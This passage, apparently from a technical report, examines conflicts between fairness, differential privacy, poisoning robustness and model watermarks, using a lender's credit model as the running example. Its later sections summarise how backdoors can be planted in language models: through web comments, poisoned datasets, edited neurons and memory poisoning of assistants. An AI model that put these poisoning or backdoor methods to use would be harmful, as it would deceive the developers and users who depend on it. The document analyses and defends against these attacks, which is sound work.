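The unavoidable extra gap is larger for equal opportunity than for demographic parity, because the relevant group is smaller and includes only minority applicants who would repay. If half the minority would repay, they make up 2.5 per cent of applicants, and the gap is about 20 points. This agrees with the COMPAS experiments, where the attacker targeted the smallest combination of group and outcome. Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that provable fairness may require strict control over data collection, and note that even a small trusted dataset can help.

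More can be guaranteed against a weaker attacker. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* by Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) considers an attacker who can choose which records to alter but can change only the recorded group, for example by having applicants misreport their ethnicity. The paper measures fairness as the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest, as in the 80 per cent rule. Its method requires a model to come close to the target ratio on the altered data and to approve enough people in each group that relabelling a few cannot change the ratio much.

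Let η be the altered share of the records and τ the target ratio. Let λ be the share of all applicants who belong to the group with the fewest approvals and whom the best fair model approves. With enough data, the method's error rate is within about 2η of the best fair model's, and its ratio falls short of τ by at most about

8ητ / (λ − 2η).

If the best fair model approves 45 per cent of the lender's minority, λ is 2.25 per cent. With 10 altered records out of 10,000, a target ratio of 80 per cent guarantees a ratio of only 49 per cent. With 100 altered records, it guarantees nothing. The method did better in tests on COMPAS and the Adult dataset, where it improved fairness with a small loss of accuracy, so the formula probably underestimates how well the method works on ordinary data.

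Celis and colleagues also proved that the method needs some minimum λ. If approvals in a group can be arbitrarily rare, even a tiny share of altered labels rules out a useful guarantee of both accuracy and fairness. For most common types of model, no method can guarantee an error rate closer than η to the best fair model's.

### Exact fairness and differential privacy

Privacy and fairness can conflict even without an attacker. In 2019, Cummings and colleagues proved that a differentially private learning method with δ = 0 cannot always satisfy equal opportunity exactly and still be more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

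A differentially private method can produce exactly the same models from every dataset of a given size, though with different probabilities. Suppose a model has no chance of resulting from dataset D. Differential privacy limits its chance of resulting from a neighbouring dataset to e^ε times zero, which is still zero. Repeating this step, one record at a time, reaches every other dataset of the same size.

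If every model the learning algorithm produces must be exactly fair on the data, then each model it could produce must be fair on every dataset. A model that approves bakers and refuses drivers, for example, is unfair on a dataset in which all the minority's good borrowers are drivers and all the majority's are bakers. Only models that approve everyone or refuse everyone meet the requirement.

The conflict depends on requiring fairness to hold exactly. Cummings and colleagues showed that a private method can satisfy an approximate version of equal opportunity with high probability and still learn something useful. As a simple example using demographic parity, suppose the lender has fixed 1,000 candidate models in advance and treats the sizes of the two groups as public. Changing one record then moves a model's approval gap by at most 0.2 percentage points and its error rate by at most 0.01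 percentage points.

The lender can choose a model at random as described for incomes, favouring models with a low sum of error and gap. At ε = 1, the chosen model has a 99 per cent chance of having a sum within about five points of the lowest available. With ten times as many records in each group, this margin falls to half a point. Small groups are again affected most, because one record has more influence on their approval rate. Exact fairness on the training data would be of little use anyway, since the rates for new applicants would still differ by chance.

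### Privacy, poisoning and fairness in one statement

Georgiev and Hopkins' argument works for any definition of a good result, so the lender can include fairness by defining a good model as one that meets its limits on both worst-case loss and the approval gap under attack. If a private training method with δ = 0 fails to produce a good model from the clean data with probability β, then with k poisoned records it fails to meet both limits with probability at most e^(kε)·β. For example, if ε = 0.01 and β is 1 per cent, the method succeeds at least 97.2 per cent of the time after an attacker replaces 100 records.

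Combining group privacy with Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bound shows that no method achieves so small a β in every case. With 1 per cent corruption and a 5 per cent minority, their attacker makes the gap at least 10.6 points wider than necessary in at least half of all runs. At ε = 0.01, this much corruption can multiply a method's probability of failure by only about 2.7. The method must therefore fail this badly in at least 18 per cent of runs on clean data, for some population and set of candidate models. At ε = 1, the factor is so large that the calculation does not rule out a method that almost never fails on clean data.

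### The argument against large models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use limits on averaging to argue that large AI models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. High accuracy seems to require more text than trusted sources can supply. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people who each type a page a day produce 10^15 words in a decade. Some of that text comes from people who have secrets, and some comes from fake accounts. Accurate models also seem to need an enormous number of parameters, d, partly to memorise their training text. The users also disagree with each other, for instance about how to complete a sentence that begins "vaccines are".

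At each training step, each user's data give a direction in which to move the d parameters, and the algorithm follows the average of these directions. Averaging is also a learning task, because the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. A method that could secure every learning task could therefore secure averaging, so any limit on secure averaging rules out such a method.

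Suppose N users each contribute a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length at most R. For every differentially private method, there is some dataset on which the squared error is at least proportional to d·R²/N², ignoring logarithmic factors. R typically grows with the square root of d, which makes the bound proportional to d²/N². If d is the number of model parameters, a small error therefore requires far more users than parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters cannot have that many users.

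Robustness is limited because no method can always tell which users are malicious. Suppose 999 users report −1 and one reports +1, and exactly one user is malicious. If the user reporting +1 is malicious, the honest average is −1. If the malicious user is among the others, the honest average is about −0.998. The reports are the same in both cases, so any method must be off by at least 0.001 in one of them. In general, f malicious users out of N can force an error of R·f/(N − f). El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of 10^12 parameters, for which R is about a million. One malicious user in a thousand can then force an error of about 1,000, or a squared error of about a million.

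An error of 1,000 is only 0.1 per cent of the length of each user's arrow, which is the same as the share of malicious users. It averages about 0.001 per parameter, however many parameters there are. A small shift in a well-chosen direction can still do serious harm, and Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a share of poison far below 0.1 per cent. The theorem measures only the length of the shift, so it cannot show whether the model behaves badly.

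Kamath describes a method whose error from poisoning is about √0.001, or 0.03, regardless of the number of parameters. This result and the theorem are both correct, despite seeming to conflict, because they make different assumptions about how users disagree. Kamath's method assumes a variance of at most 1 in every direction, so differences between people are spread over many directions. The impossibility proof puts all the disagreement in one direction, where the variance in this example is about 4 billion. Real users presumably fall somewhere in between, and the argument for impossibility is stronger the closer they are to the proof's assumption. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest and each honest user supplies plenty of similar data, but they consider that unrealistic for language.

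The argument about privacy is stronger. The privacy term in Kamath's formula, √(d/(nε)), is small only when there are many more records (n) than parameters (d), even for well-behaved data. Liu and colleagues cite lower bounds that grow with d in the same way. However, these bounds apply to errors in the parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can give the same answers. If a network's behaviour depends mainly on a few directions in parameter space, noise in the others may do little harm. A limit on learning tasks in general also does not show that language modelling is one of the hard cases. The argument rules out a universal method for making accurate models secure, but it does not establish how much accuracy a particular language model would have to lose.

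El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that even perfect differential privacy would fail to protect some secrets, because people write about one another. For example, removing a child's own data from the training set would not remove emails in which the parents discuss the child's illness.

### When privacy makes attackers stronger

In Kamath's formula, the effects of privacy and poisoning add up without making each other worse. Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, found something similar when people do not trust the organisation that collects their data. Each person randomises their own record before sending it, as in the survey about illegal drugs. They proved that the error is at least as large as the error from privacy alone, and at least about as large as the error from corruption alone. For averages, medians and some other quantities, they found methods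 whose error matches the larger of the two up to a constant factor. They found no problem in which privacy prevented robustness.

Their result assumes that corruption happens before the randomisation. Corruption afterwards can do more damage, as the drug survey shows. Suppose 1 per cent of the participants want to inflate the estimate. If they lie about their habits but obey the coins, they can raise it by at most one percentage point. If they ignore the coins and always answer "yes", they can raise it by 1.5 points. If the surveyor strengthens the privacy by having people answer truthfully only a tenth of the time (an ε of about 0.2), participants who obey the procedure can still add only one point, but those who ignore it can add 5.5. This is because the surveyor has to scale up the answers to correct for the randomness, which also magnifies the false ones.

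In 2023 Allouah and colleagues proved that distributed learning faces a similar conflict, which they called a trilemma between privacy, robustness and utility. Several machines train one model together. The honest ones add noise to their messages because they don't trust the server or one another, while the malicious ones can send anything. They proved a lower limit on the error of any method and designed one that essentially reaches it. Part of that error is the share of malicious machines multiplied by a term that grows as ε shrinks, because false messages are harder to distinguish from honest ones when the honest ones are noisy. Several lenders that train a model together without a party they all trust can't avoid this extra error, but a single lender can if it keeps its records in one place and adds noise only during its own training.

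## Combining several defences in one model

The lender has to build its model from defences that already exist. Two defences that work well separately can fail when combined, because one may remove something the other depends on.

### Watermarks that other defences erase

A company can plant a watermark, a deliberate backdoor, in its model so that it can later prove that a rival has copied it. For example, a lender could add 100 invented applications with randomly chosen decisions to its training data. If a rival's model gives the same decision on nearly all of them, it is almost certainly a copy, because an independent model would match only about half.

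In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) combined three kinds of ownership mark with differentially private training and with adversarial training. They trained more than 1,000 models on three standard sets of small images.

Differential privacy largely destroyed the watermark. The watermark relies on the network memorising 100 unusual images with planted labels, and private training is designed to prevent such memorisation. Networks trained without differential privacy gave the planted label for at least 97 per cent of these images. With differential privacy at ε = 3, they did so for only 12 to 36 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

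Adversarial training left the watermark intact but became less effective. With a watermark, accuracy under attack fell from 69 to 51 per cent on images of clothing and from 82 to 65 per cent on colour photographs. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the network represents the watermark images much like ordinary ones. The random labels on the watermark images would then make it easier for an attacker to find a small change that leads to a wrong answer.

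The results were different for radioactive data, a mark that shows whether someone has trained a model on a particular dataset. The dataset's owner slightly alters some of the images, here a tenth of them, and a model trained on the dataset then fits the altered images better than the originals. The mark survived private training, probably because the alterations all push the model in the same direction and no single image needs much influence. Adversarial training erased it because that method replaces every training image with an altered one.

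The third kind, a fingerprint, adds nothing to the model. The owner tests whether a suspect model treats the owner's training records differently from new ones, as a copy would. Fingerprints survived both defences, but they also misidentified models trained independently on similar data as copies. A lender that relied on one might wrongly accuse a competitor of copying its model because the two had similar customers.

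Szyller and Asokan tried weakening each defence to accommodate the other and found no setting in which both worked well. They then applied privacy noise only to the ordinary images and trained the watermark without it. This restored the watermark almost completely on two datasets and to 67 per cent on the third. They question whether such a model still counts as private. If the watermark images contain nobody's data, the privacy guarantee for everyone else should still hold, because further training that never uses their records cannot reveal more about them. The same separation did little to help adversarial training.

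### Predicting a conflict without training a model

Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work, since eleven defences make 55 pairs and 165 sets of three. Duddu and colleagues therefore designed Def\Con, a short procedure that predicts whether two defences will conflict. It starts from the stage at which each defence acts.

| Stage | Defences in the tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | Watermarks in the training data, to identify either a copied model or a misused dataset |
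| During training | Adversarial training; differential privacy; a fairness penalty; fine-tuning on clean data to remove poison; a watermark built into the training objective |
| After training | Pruning, which deletes parameters that seem to serve a backdoor; a watermark in the model's answers; fingerprints; explanations |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Check whether the two defences act at the same stage. If they do, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
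2. Look at what the later defence changes. If it changes the whole model or every record, it will overwrite the earlier one, so predict a conflict. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing, predict that the two are compatible.
3. Check whether the earlier defence makes use of a weakness, as a watermark makes use of a backdoor. If it doesn't, predict that the two are compatible.
4. Check whether the later defence protects against that weakness, intentionally or not. If it does, predict a conflict. Otherwise predict that the two are compatible.

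A model's owner can train it with differential privacy and then put a watermark in its answers. The owner deliberately gives a wrong answer to about one query in 500, and anyone who trains a copy on the answers copies these errors too. The two defences act at different stages, and differential privacy does not make use of a weakness, so by step 3 they should be compatible. In the experiment, ε stayed the same, and copies of the model reproduced the watermark as well as they did without private training. The lender could therefore have both, provided it put the watermark in the answers instead of the training data.

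Watermarking the training data and later fine-tuning the model to remove poison also combines defences that act at different stages. But the watermark is a backdoor and fine-tuning removes backdoors, so we should expect a conflict under step 4. On images of clothing, fine-tuning cut the watermark's success from 99.9 to 10.2 per cent, about what a model without a watermark would score. Better settings did not help. Fine-tuning does not distinguish the owner's backdoor from an attacker's, so it cannot remove only the attacker's.

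### How well the predictions did

Def\Con correctly predicted the outcomes of seven of eight combinations that other researchers had already tested. This is weak evidence, because Duddu and colleagues refined the procedure using earlier results, and six of the eight came from Szyller and Asokan. In the remaining case, it wrongly predicted that radioactive data and differential privacy would conflict.

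The 30 new combinations are a better test, and Def\Con got 27 right. However, 22 of the 30 were compatible, so always answering "compatible" would have got 22 right. Def\Con correctly identified all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts. A simpler rule, that defences conflict only if they act at the same stage, identified none of the eight.

All three errors were therefore combinations that Def\Con had wrongly predicted would not conflict. Better settings later resolved the conflict between two watermarks. The second conflict was serious, because pruning a network after adversarial training cut its accuracy under attack from 37 per cent to zero on photographs of faces. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same parameters store what the network learned from poisoned data and from adversarial training. In the third case, a fairness penalty made the fingerprint useless, perhaps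 by moving the model's decision boundary.

The tests also leave out the combinations that matter most to the lender. Adversarial training, differential privacy and the fairness penalty all act during training and change the whole model, so Def\Con predicts that any two of them will conflict. Duddu and colleagues left these pairs for later work. A developer could train for one defence and then the other, or alternate between them, but neither is a standard way to use these methods.

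For three or more defences, the procedure checks them pair by pair and tries different orders for those that act at the same stage. Duddu and colleagues combined pairs that had worked into sets of three and found that these could work too. One set combined a fairness penalty, pruning and explanations in a network that predicted from a photograph whether someone was under 30. The gap in error rates between men and women was 28 points with no defence, 11 with the fairness penalty alone and 8 with all three defences. The success rate of a backdoor attack fell from almost 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

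These sets show that three defences can coexist. Duddu and colleagues tested only sets that Def\Con had approved, so their results do not measure how often it is right about sets of three defences. None of the sets included differential privacy, so none covered robustness, privacy and fairness together.

### What "effective" means

Duddu and colleagues call a combination effective if each defence does about as well as it does alone. If any score is clearly worse on either of their two image datasets, they count the pair as a conflict. Szyller and Asokan use explicit thresholds for a conflict, such as a loss of more than 10 points of accuracy under attack or 30 points of watermark accuracy. Different thresholds would have produced a different list of conflicts.

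A combination can count as effective and still protect poorly. On the photographs of faces, accuracy under attack was 37 per cent with adversarial training alone and 39 per cent with explanations added. The pair therefore counts as effective, although random guessing would be right half the time. The definition also does not include the model's ordinary accuracy, which fell from 80 to 69 per cent in the three-defence example above.

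Most of these scores were measured with particular attacks on small networks over five training runs. A better attack could lower them, and they are not evidence about a larger model or another dataset. Differential privacy is the exception, because ε comes from a proof about the training algorithm. For the other defences in a combination, "effective" means that the attacks Duddu and colleagues tried did no better than before.

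### The Pareto front

Even when defences do not cancel each other out, each may cost something in another property. Suppose the lender has trained three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 14 points |
| B | 86% | 70% | 12 points |
| C | 84% | 66% | 13 points |

B is better than C in every column, so the lender has no reason to use C. Choosing between A and B is harder because A is more accurate on ordinary applications, while B is more robust and has a smaller gap. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of options for which no other option improves one property without worsening another.

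If C's gap were 5 points instead of 13, C would join the front, because its gap would be the smallest of the three. A lender that compared only accuracy and robustness would still reject C.

In their guidance for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to maximise all the properties of a trustworthy system at once, and that usually no trade-off is mathematically best. They recommend that researchers evaluate every new defence on all the properties together and plot the results against the Pareto front.

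They also acknowledge that this increases the computation needed for evaluation. If the lender tries every combination of five settings for each of three defences, it must train 125 models, or 625 if it repeats each run five times. The result may still be inconclusive, because a new method that is better on one property and worse on another is not clearly an improvement.

A measured front also includes only models that somebody has trained, so a better method may beat every point on it, unless one of the proved limits rules that out.

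### Training for several properties at once

Instead of adding one defence after another, a developer can write several goals into a single training problem, for example by minimising

ordinary loss + a · (worst-case loss under attack) + b · (gap between groups),

where a and b are weights that the developer chooses. Different weights give different models, but a weighted sum can miss part of the front. Suppose one model loses 4 points of accuracy under attack and has a gap of 14, another loses 10 and has a gap of 10, and a third loses 14 and has a gap of 4. If their ordinary loss is the same, all three are on the front. Yet with any positive weights on the two figures, the middle model scores worse than at least one of the others. The lender would find it by setting a limit instead, such as a gap of at most 10 points, and choosing the most robust model within that limit.

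Differential privacy does not fit into the sum because it depends on how the algorithm trains, not on how well the finished model scores, so researchers combine it with other goals by changing the training steps. According to Duddu and colleagues' survey, Bu and colleagues built privacy noise into adversarial training without losing the privacy guarantee. Yaghini and colleagues added a fairness penalty to private training and measured the fairness gap on public data, so this measurement used none of the privacy budget. Most such methods suit only one pair of properties, and sometimes only one type of model. Duddu and colleagues found no earlier work that combined more than two defences.

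*FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) leaves the final choice to people. The system trains models with different privacy budgets and fairness limits and shows the resulting trade-off front. Users state their requirements in set phrases, which the system turns into numbers. A "strict" fairness limit, for instance, means a gap of at most 3 points. The system picks the best-performing model that meets the requirements and records the choice and the reasons for it in a "selection contract".

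With ε = 1, the chosen models met their targets for fairness and accuracy on three of five datasets. The figures for the Adult census records are hard to reconcile. The chosen model's accuracy is 82 per cent, but elsewhere in the paper private models reach only 68 per cent on the same data, even with the much weaker privacy guarantee of ε = 10. In another comparison, enforcing fairness and privacy together cut accuracy from 80 to 51 per cent, close to random guessing. The system does not address robustness.

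Mapping a Pareto front also weakens privacy, because the ε values of models trained on the same borrowers add up. If the lender shows people the results for ten models, the total privacy loss is greater than the ε of the model it chooses.

### Tools for measuring interactions

Amulet, the library by Waheed and colleagues, makes it easier to find out how a defence affects other risks. It covers eight risks and includes measures for each and attacks for nearly all. A developer can apply adversarial training, for example, and then run a membership inference attack on the result without rewriting either program, because all the parts use the same format. Waheed and colleagues later added a language model with three billion parameters, and their differential privacy code ran on it unchanged.

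Amulet is designed to cover many risks rather than any one in depth, so it includes only one attack for most of them. A defence may therefore look harmless in Amulet only because a stronger attack is missing. The library also has no defence against property inference or the inference of a hidden attribute. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues point to TrustLLM, a set of tests for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics.

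### Who should choose

Vassilev and colleagues leave it to organisations to decide which properties to put first. The lender loses money if accuracy falls, but past borrowers suffer if their records leak, and minority applicants suffer if the gap is wide. A lender that decides alone is therefore likely to give too little weight to privacy and fairness.

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* reports a survey in which 777 people in the United States made such choices. Each person considered one kind of automated decision (mortgages, hiring, prison sentences or health insurance) and chose between paired outcomes, such as strongly biased but otherwise correct results or unbiased but highly incorrect ones. The table shows the percentage who preferred the first property to the second. "Privacy" here means hiding whether someone's record was in the training data, and "security" means resistance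 to manipulation.

| Preference | Mortgages | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 75 | 68 |
| Accuracy over security | 74 | 72 |
| Security over fairness | 67 | 49 |
| Privacy over security | 67 | 43 |
| Privacy over fairness | 60 | 24 |

For mortgages, participants favoured fairness less than the alternative in every comparison, but in hiring, three-quarters put it ahead of privacy. One reason for the difference may be the private information involved, which was a criminal record in hiring and membership of a minority in mortgages. Some participants thought employers ought to know about criminal records.

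The lender cannot take its weights directly from this table. The survey described bias as favouring people with brown hair, to avoid real prejudices, and some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another. The researchers warn that such wording can change people's answers, even though favouring one group shuts others out. The survey also asked people to choose between strong bias and highly incorrect results, a choice that few real models require.

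A majority vote is a poor way to decide how much unfairness a minority should bear. Some participants accepted favouritism because most people would still get correct results, but that doesn't help those who get incorrect ones. It would be better for the law to limit the gap, ε and losses under attack, and for the lender to choose the most accurate model within those limits. People affected by the decisions should have a say in setting the limits. If no model meets them all, the lender can leave the decisions to its staff, which many people would prefer. In the survey, 73 per cent found human decisions on mortgages acceptable, compared with 46 per cent for automated ones.

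Sometimes no single party chooses all of a model's defences. Szyller and Asokan describe a company that buys marked data from one supplier, has another supplier train the model with a watermark, and itself wants adversarial training. Adversarial training would erase the first supplier's mark, and the second supplier's watermark would weaken the adversarial training. They suggest that suppliers tell customers in advance which training methods their products cannot withstand.

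## Why guarantees are hard to keep in deployed systems

Suppose the lender finds defences that work together, and on the day of release its model meets every limit in the joint requirement. Each limit depends on assumptions, for example that an attacker controls at most k training records. If an assumption is false, even a valid proof based on it doesn't apply to the system people are using. Many of these assumptions concern things the lender controls only partly, such as where its data come from and who will apply for loans next year.

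### Poison from the open web

A certificate that covers 119 added records is useful only if there is reason to believe that an attacker added no more than that. Developers of language models rarely have such a reason, because they train on web pages where strangers can post text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in a page's public comments would reach a model's training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers in their own copies, without posting anything on real sites. They processed these pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training set.

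Of the pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 72 per cent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these shares gives a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013), which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would post far fewer than 190,000 times.

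The two studies' figures are hard to combine, however. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged about 1,700 tokens and the inserted comments only about 50, so 250 comments would contain about 3 per cent as much poison as 250 documents. In Graf and colleagues' own training experiments, the smallest dose for the largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the same success rate, inserting that many comments would take about 8 million attempts. The rate comes from a simulation with one set of filters, and real sites may block automated posts, while other developers may filter more or less strictly.

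In those experiments, the poisoned text praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With the smallest amount of poison, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the promoted company in 63.7 per cent of comparisons, up from 52.5 per cent. After the model had also been trained on clean data to follow instructions, the difference was only 2.3 points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors in agents.

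Developers could strip comments from pages before training, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Some already use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison that looked like gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

Stripping out comments does not stop a site's owner from supplying poisoned data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty computer code. The organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and promise a practically endless supply of poisoned data. Landymore reported no damaged model, and wrote that it was unclear how many sites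 would take part and whether companies could easily filter the material out. Faulty code would presumably lower a model's general quality rather than plant a backdoor, so its share of the training text would matter more than the number of documents.

### Datasets and models from other people

Developers also adapt models using datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that others have published. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's programs on the user's machine. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests of three ways an attacker could enter an agent's supply chain. The most direct was to contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust.

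An attacker who can alter a finished model doesn't need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a hidden behaviour in a capable agent model. A certificate that limits the effect of k poisoned records does not cover such edits, because the training records are all genuine. The same paper reports that leading AI agents can detect the edits, which look unusual among the model's other parameters. As with Neural Cleanse, the value of this detection depends on whether it still works against attackers who know about it.

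A buyer also cannot rely on further training to remove backdoors from a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that several kinds of safety training failed to do so in experiments by Anthropic.

### Retraining and changing borrowers

Lenders retrain their models as new records arrive, and every new version needs its own guarantees. Suppose a lender retrains monthly on all its records, with ε = 1 each time. Over a year, the versions have a combined ε of up to 12. An observer who saves them all, and who starts with even odds that a certain borrower is in the data, could become 99.9994 per cent sure, compared with 73 per cent from a single version. To keep the yearly total at 1, the lender would have to train each version with an ε of about 0.08, which requires far more noise.

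If another company fine-tunes the lender's model on its own records, the privacy guarantee for the lender's borrowers still holds, but the limits on worst-case loss and on the approval gap do not, because they apply to a model with particular parameters, which fine-tuning changes.

A model can stop meeting its limits even if nobody alters it. The version of the lender's model that satisfies equalized odds approves, in both groups, 75 per cent of applicants who would repay and 15 per cent of those who would not. If a factory closes and the share of minority applicants who would repay falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the model will approve 39 per cent of minority applicants instead of 45. The gap between the groups' approval rates grows from 15 to 21 points, although equalized odds still holds.

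A robustness certificate for a lending model stays valid when the economy changes, but if people with a certain income used to repay their loans and no longer do, the model will consistently make the wrong decision about them. The lender may also be slow to notice its mistakes, because the people it wrongly refuses leave no repayment records that could be used to correct the model.

### Auditing fairness without knowing people's groups

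To measure the approval gap, the lender has to know which applicants belong to the minority. European data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not on the list, so a lender can audit for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

The lender could guess people's ethnicity from their names and postcodes, but wrong guesses would make the approval gap look smaller than it is. Suppose it labels 5 per cent of applicants as minority, the true minority share, but only 60 per cent of those labels are right. The model then approves 51 per cent of the people labelled as minority and 59.7 per cent of everyone else. The audit measures a gap of less than 9 points when the true gap is 15.

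*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access, record their reasons, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for a narrow exception with strong safeguards.

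These conditions protect applicants, but they make it harder to detect attacks on fairness. A lender that corrects its model and deletes the ethnicity data would have to collect the data again to repeat the audit after the next retraining, when somebody may have poisoned the new records. The ban on sharing also seems to prevent the lender from simply handing the records to an outside auditor, who might be more willing than the lender to report a wide gap.

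### What tests and proofs leave out

Waheed and colleagues found that software for testing models mostly covers one property at a time. It also can only run attacks that somebody has thought of. Searching for unknown backdoors quickly becomes impractical. If the lender suspects that a particular loan amount triggers approval, it can try every whole-dollar sum up to $50,000. If the trigger combines a sum with one of 1,000 postcodes, there are 50 million combinations. For a language model whose trigger could be any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion, which would take about four years to test at a million per second.

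Exact proof runs into the same problem. In a common type of neural network, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the most damaging change to an application is easy to find. But 1,000 units have 2^1000 possible patterns, a number with 302 digits. Computer scientists have proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Programs can often rule out most patterns early, so they can verify small networks exactly.

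Checking every possible poisoned dataset is harder still. The number of ways to choose which 100 of the lender's 10,000 records to replace has 242 digits, even before counting what could replace them, and checking each choice would require training a new model. Voting certificates avoid this search, but they leave many safe decisions uncertified. Even unlimited computing power would not be enough to guarantee fairness, because the approval gap depends on people who haven't applied yet.

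### Agents, tools and memory

All these difficulties arise with a single model that takes an input and returns an answer. A guarantee about a language model covers only part of an agent, which combines the model with tools, such as file and database access, and often with a memory that carries over between tasks.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Marketplaces for plugins (small add-on programs) lock each plugin to a reviewed version. Four coding agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, selected the reviewed version but never checked that the code they ended up with matched it. An attacker could exploit this to run code on a developer's machine without any action by the developer. The flaw was in the software around the language model, so making the model more robust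 would not have fixed it. Trent adds that coding agents have the same access rights as the developers who use them, so an attacker who takes over an agent gains those rights too.

When an AI assistant has memory, an attack can take effect long after it happens. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which skews the assistant's later advice. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare suppliers of computing services. It strongly recommends one, and the company signs a contract worth millions. A test that starts each conversation with an empty memory would miss this attack. Microsoft has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several of the previously reported behaviours.

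An evasion certificate covers changes to one input up to a stated size, r. An agent reads web pages and emails that an attacker may have written entirely, so a certificate with a small r doesn't cover what the attacker can do. Agents also take many steps, and one that resists manipulation 99.9 per cent of the time at each step has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps, if the steps are independent.

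Differential privacy limits what a model learns about any one person in training, but not what it can look up through tools afterwards. Suppose a lender trains an assistant with differential privacy at ε = 1 and then connects it to the customer database. An attacker who manipulates the assistant may get it to look up a customer's record and reveal it in full.

### What ordinary security practice adds

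Some assumptions behind a guarantee are about an organisation, and security staff can help make them true. Access control, for example, can justify a value of k. Suppose a larger lender has a certificate that covers 119 added records and lets each broker submit at most 25 records per training run. The certificate then covers any four dishonest brokers, whatever they submit, but not five. The lender also has to check that no one person is running several of the brokers' accounts.

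Access control does little to prevent misuse by people who need access to do their jobs. An insider told *The Register* that members of Poison Fountain, a campaign that targets crawlers from outside, work for major US AI companies. Employees who want to damage models might have permission to change training data. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve changes.

Provenance records show where data and models came from and who has changed them. They often include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the lender compares the hash of a downloaded model with the one its supplier published, it can detect whether somebody edited the model's neurons in between. A matching hash does not show that the supplier was honest, or that the records were true when a broker first submitted them. The plugin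 flaw shows that pinning a version does not help if the software never verifies what it received.

Monitoring can catch attacks and population changes that tests before release missed, but it takes time. Suppose the lender receives 100 applications a week, five of them from the minority, and poisoning has lowered the minority's approval rate from 45 to 25 per cent. After five weeks and about 25 minority applications, the fall is about twice the typical random error in the approval rate. By then, the model has refused roughly five people it would otherwise have approved. Detecting a fall from 45 to 40 per cent at the same standard would take about 400 minority applications, or more than a year and a half. A membership inference attack may leave no sign, since its queries can look like ordinary applications.

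Audit trails, which log who did what and when, can show which records to restore before retraining. Retraining may repair the model's accuracy and its approval gap, but it cannot recover private information that an attacker has already copied. Detailed logs also contain personal data, so the lender has to protect them and decide how long to keep them. The duty under EU law to delete ethnicity data from a fairness audit can conflict with an investigator's wish to keep everything.

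### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest duties for uses that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among these uses, so the lender would have to comply if it operated in the EU. Several of the duties correspond closely to the properties in the lender's joint requirement:

| Subject | What the law requires of a high-risk system |
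|---|---|
| Data | Relevant and sufficiently representative datasets, as free of errors as possible, with checks for harmful bias |
| Accuracy and robustness | An appropriate level of both throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity | Resilience to outsiders' attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance; where appropriate, measures against poisoned data, tampered models, evasion and attacks on confidentiality |
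| Personal data | Compliance with separate data protection law, which continues to apply |

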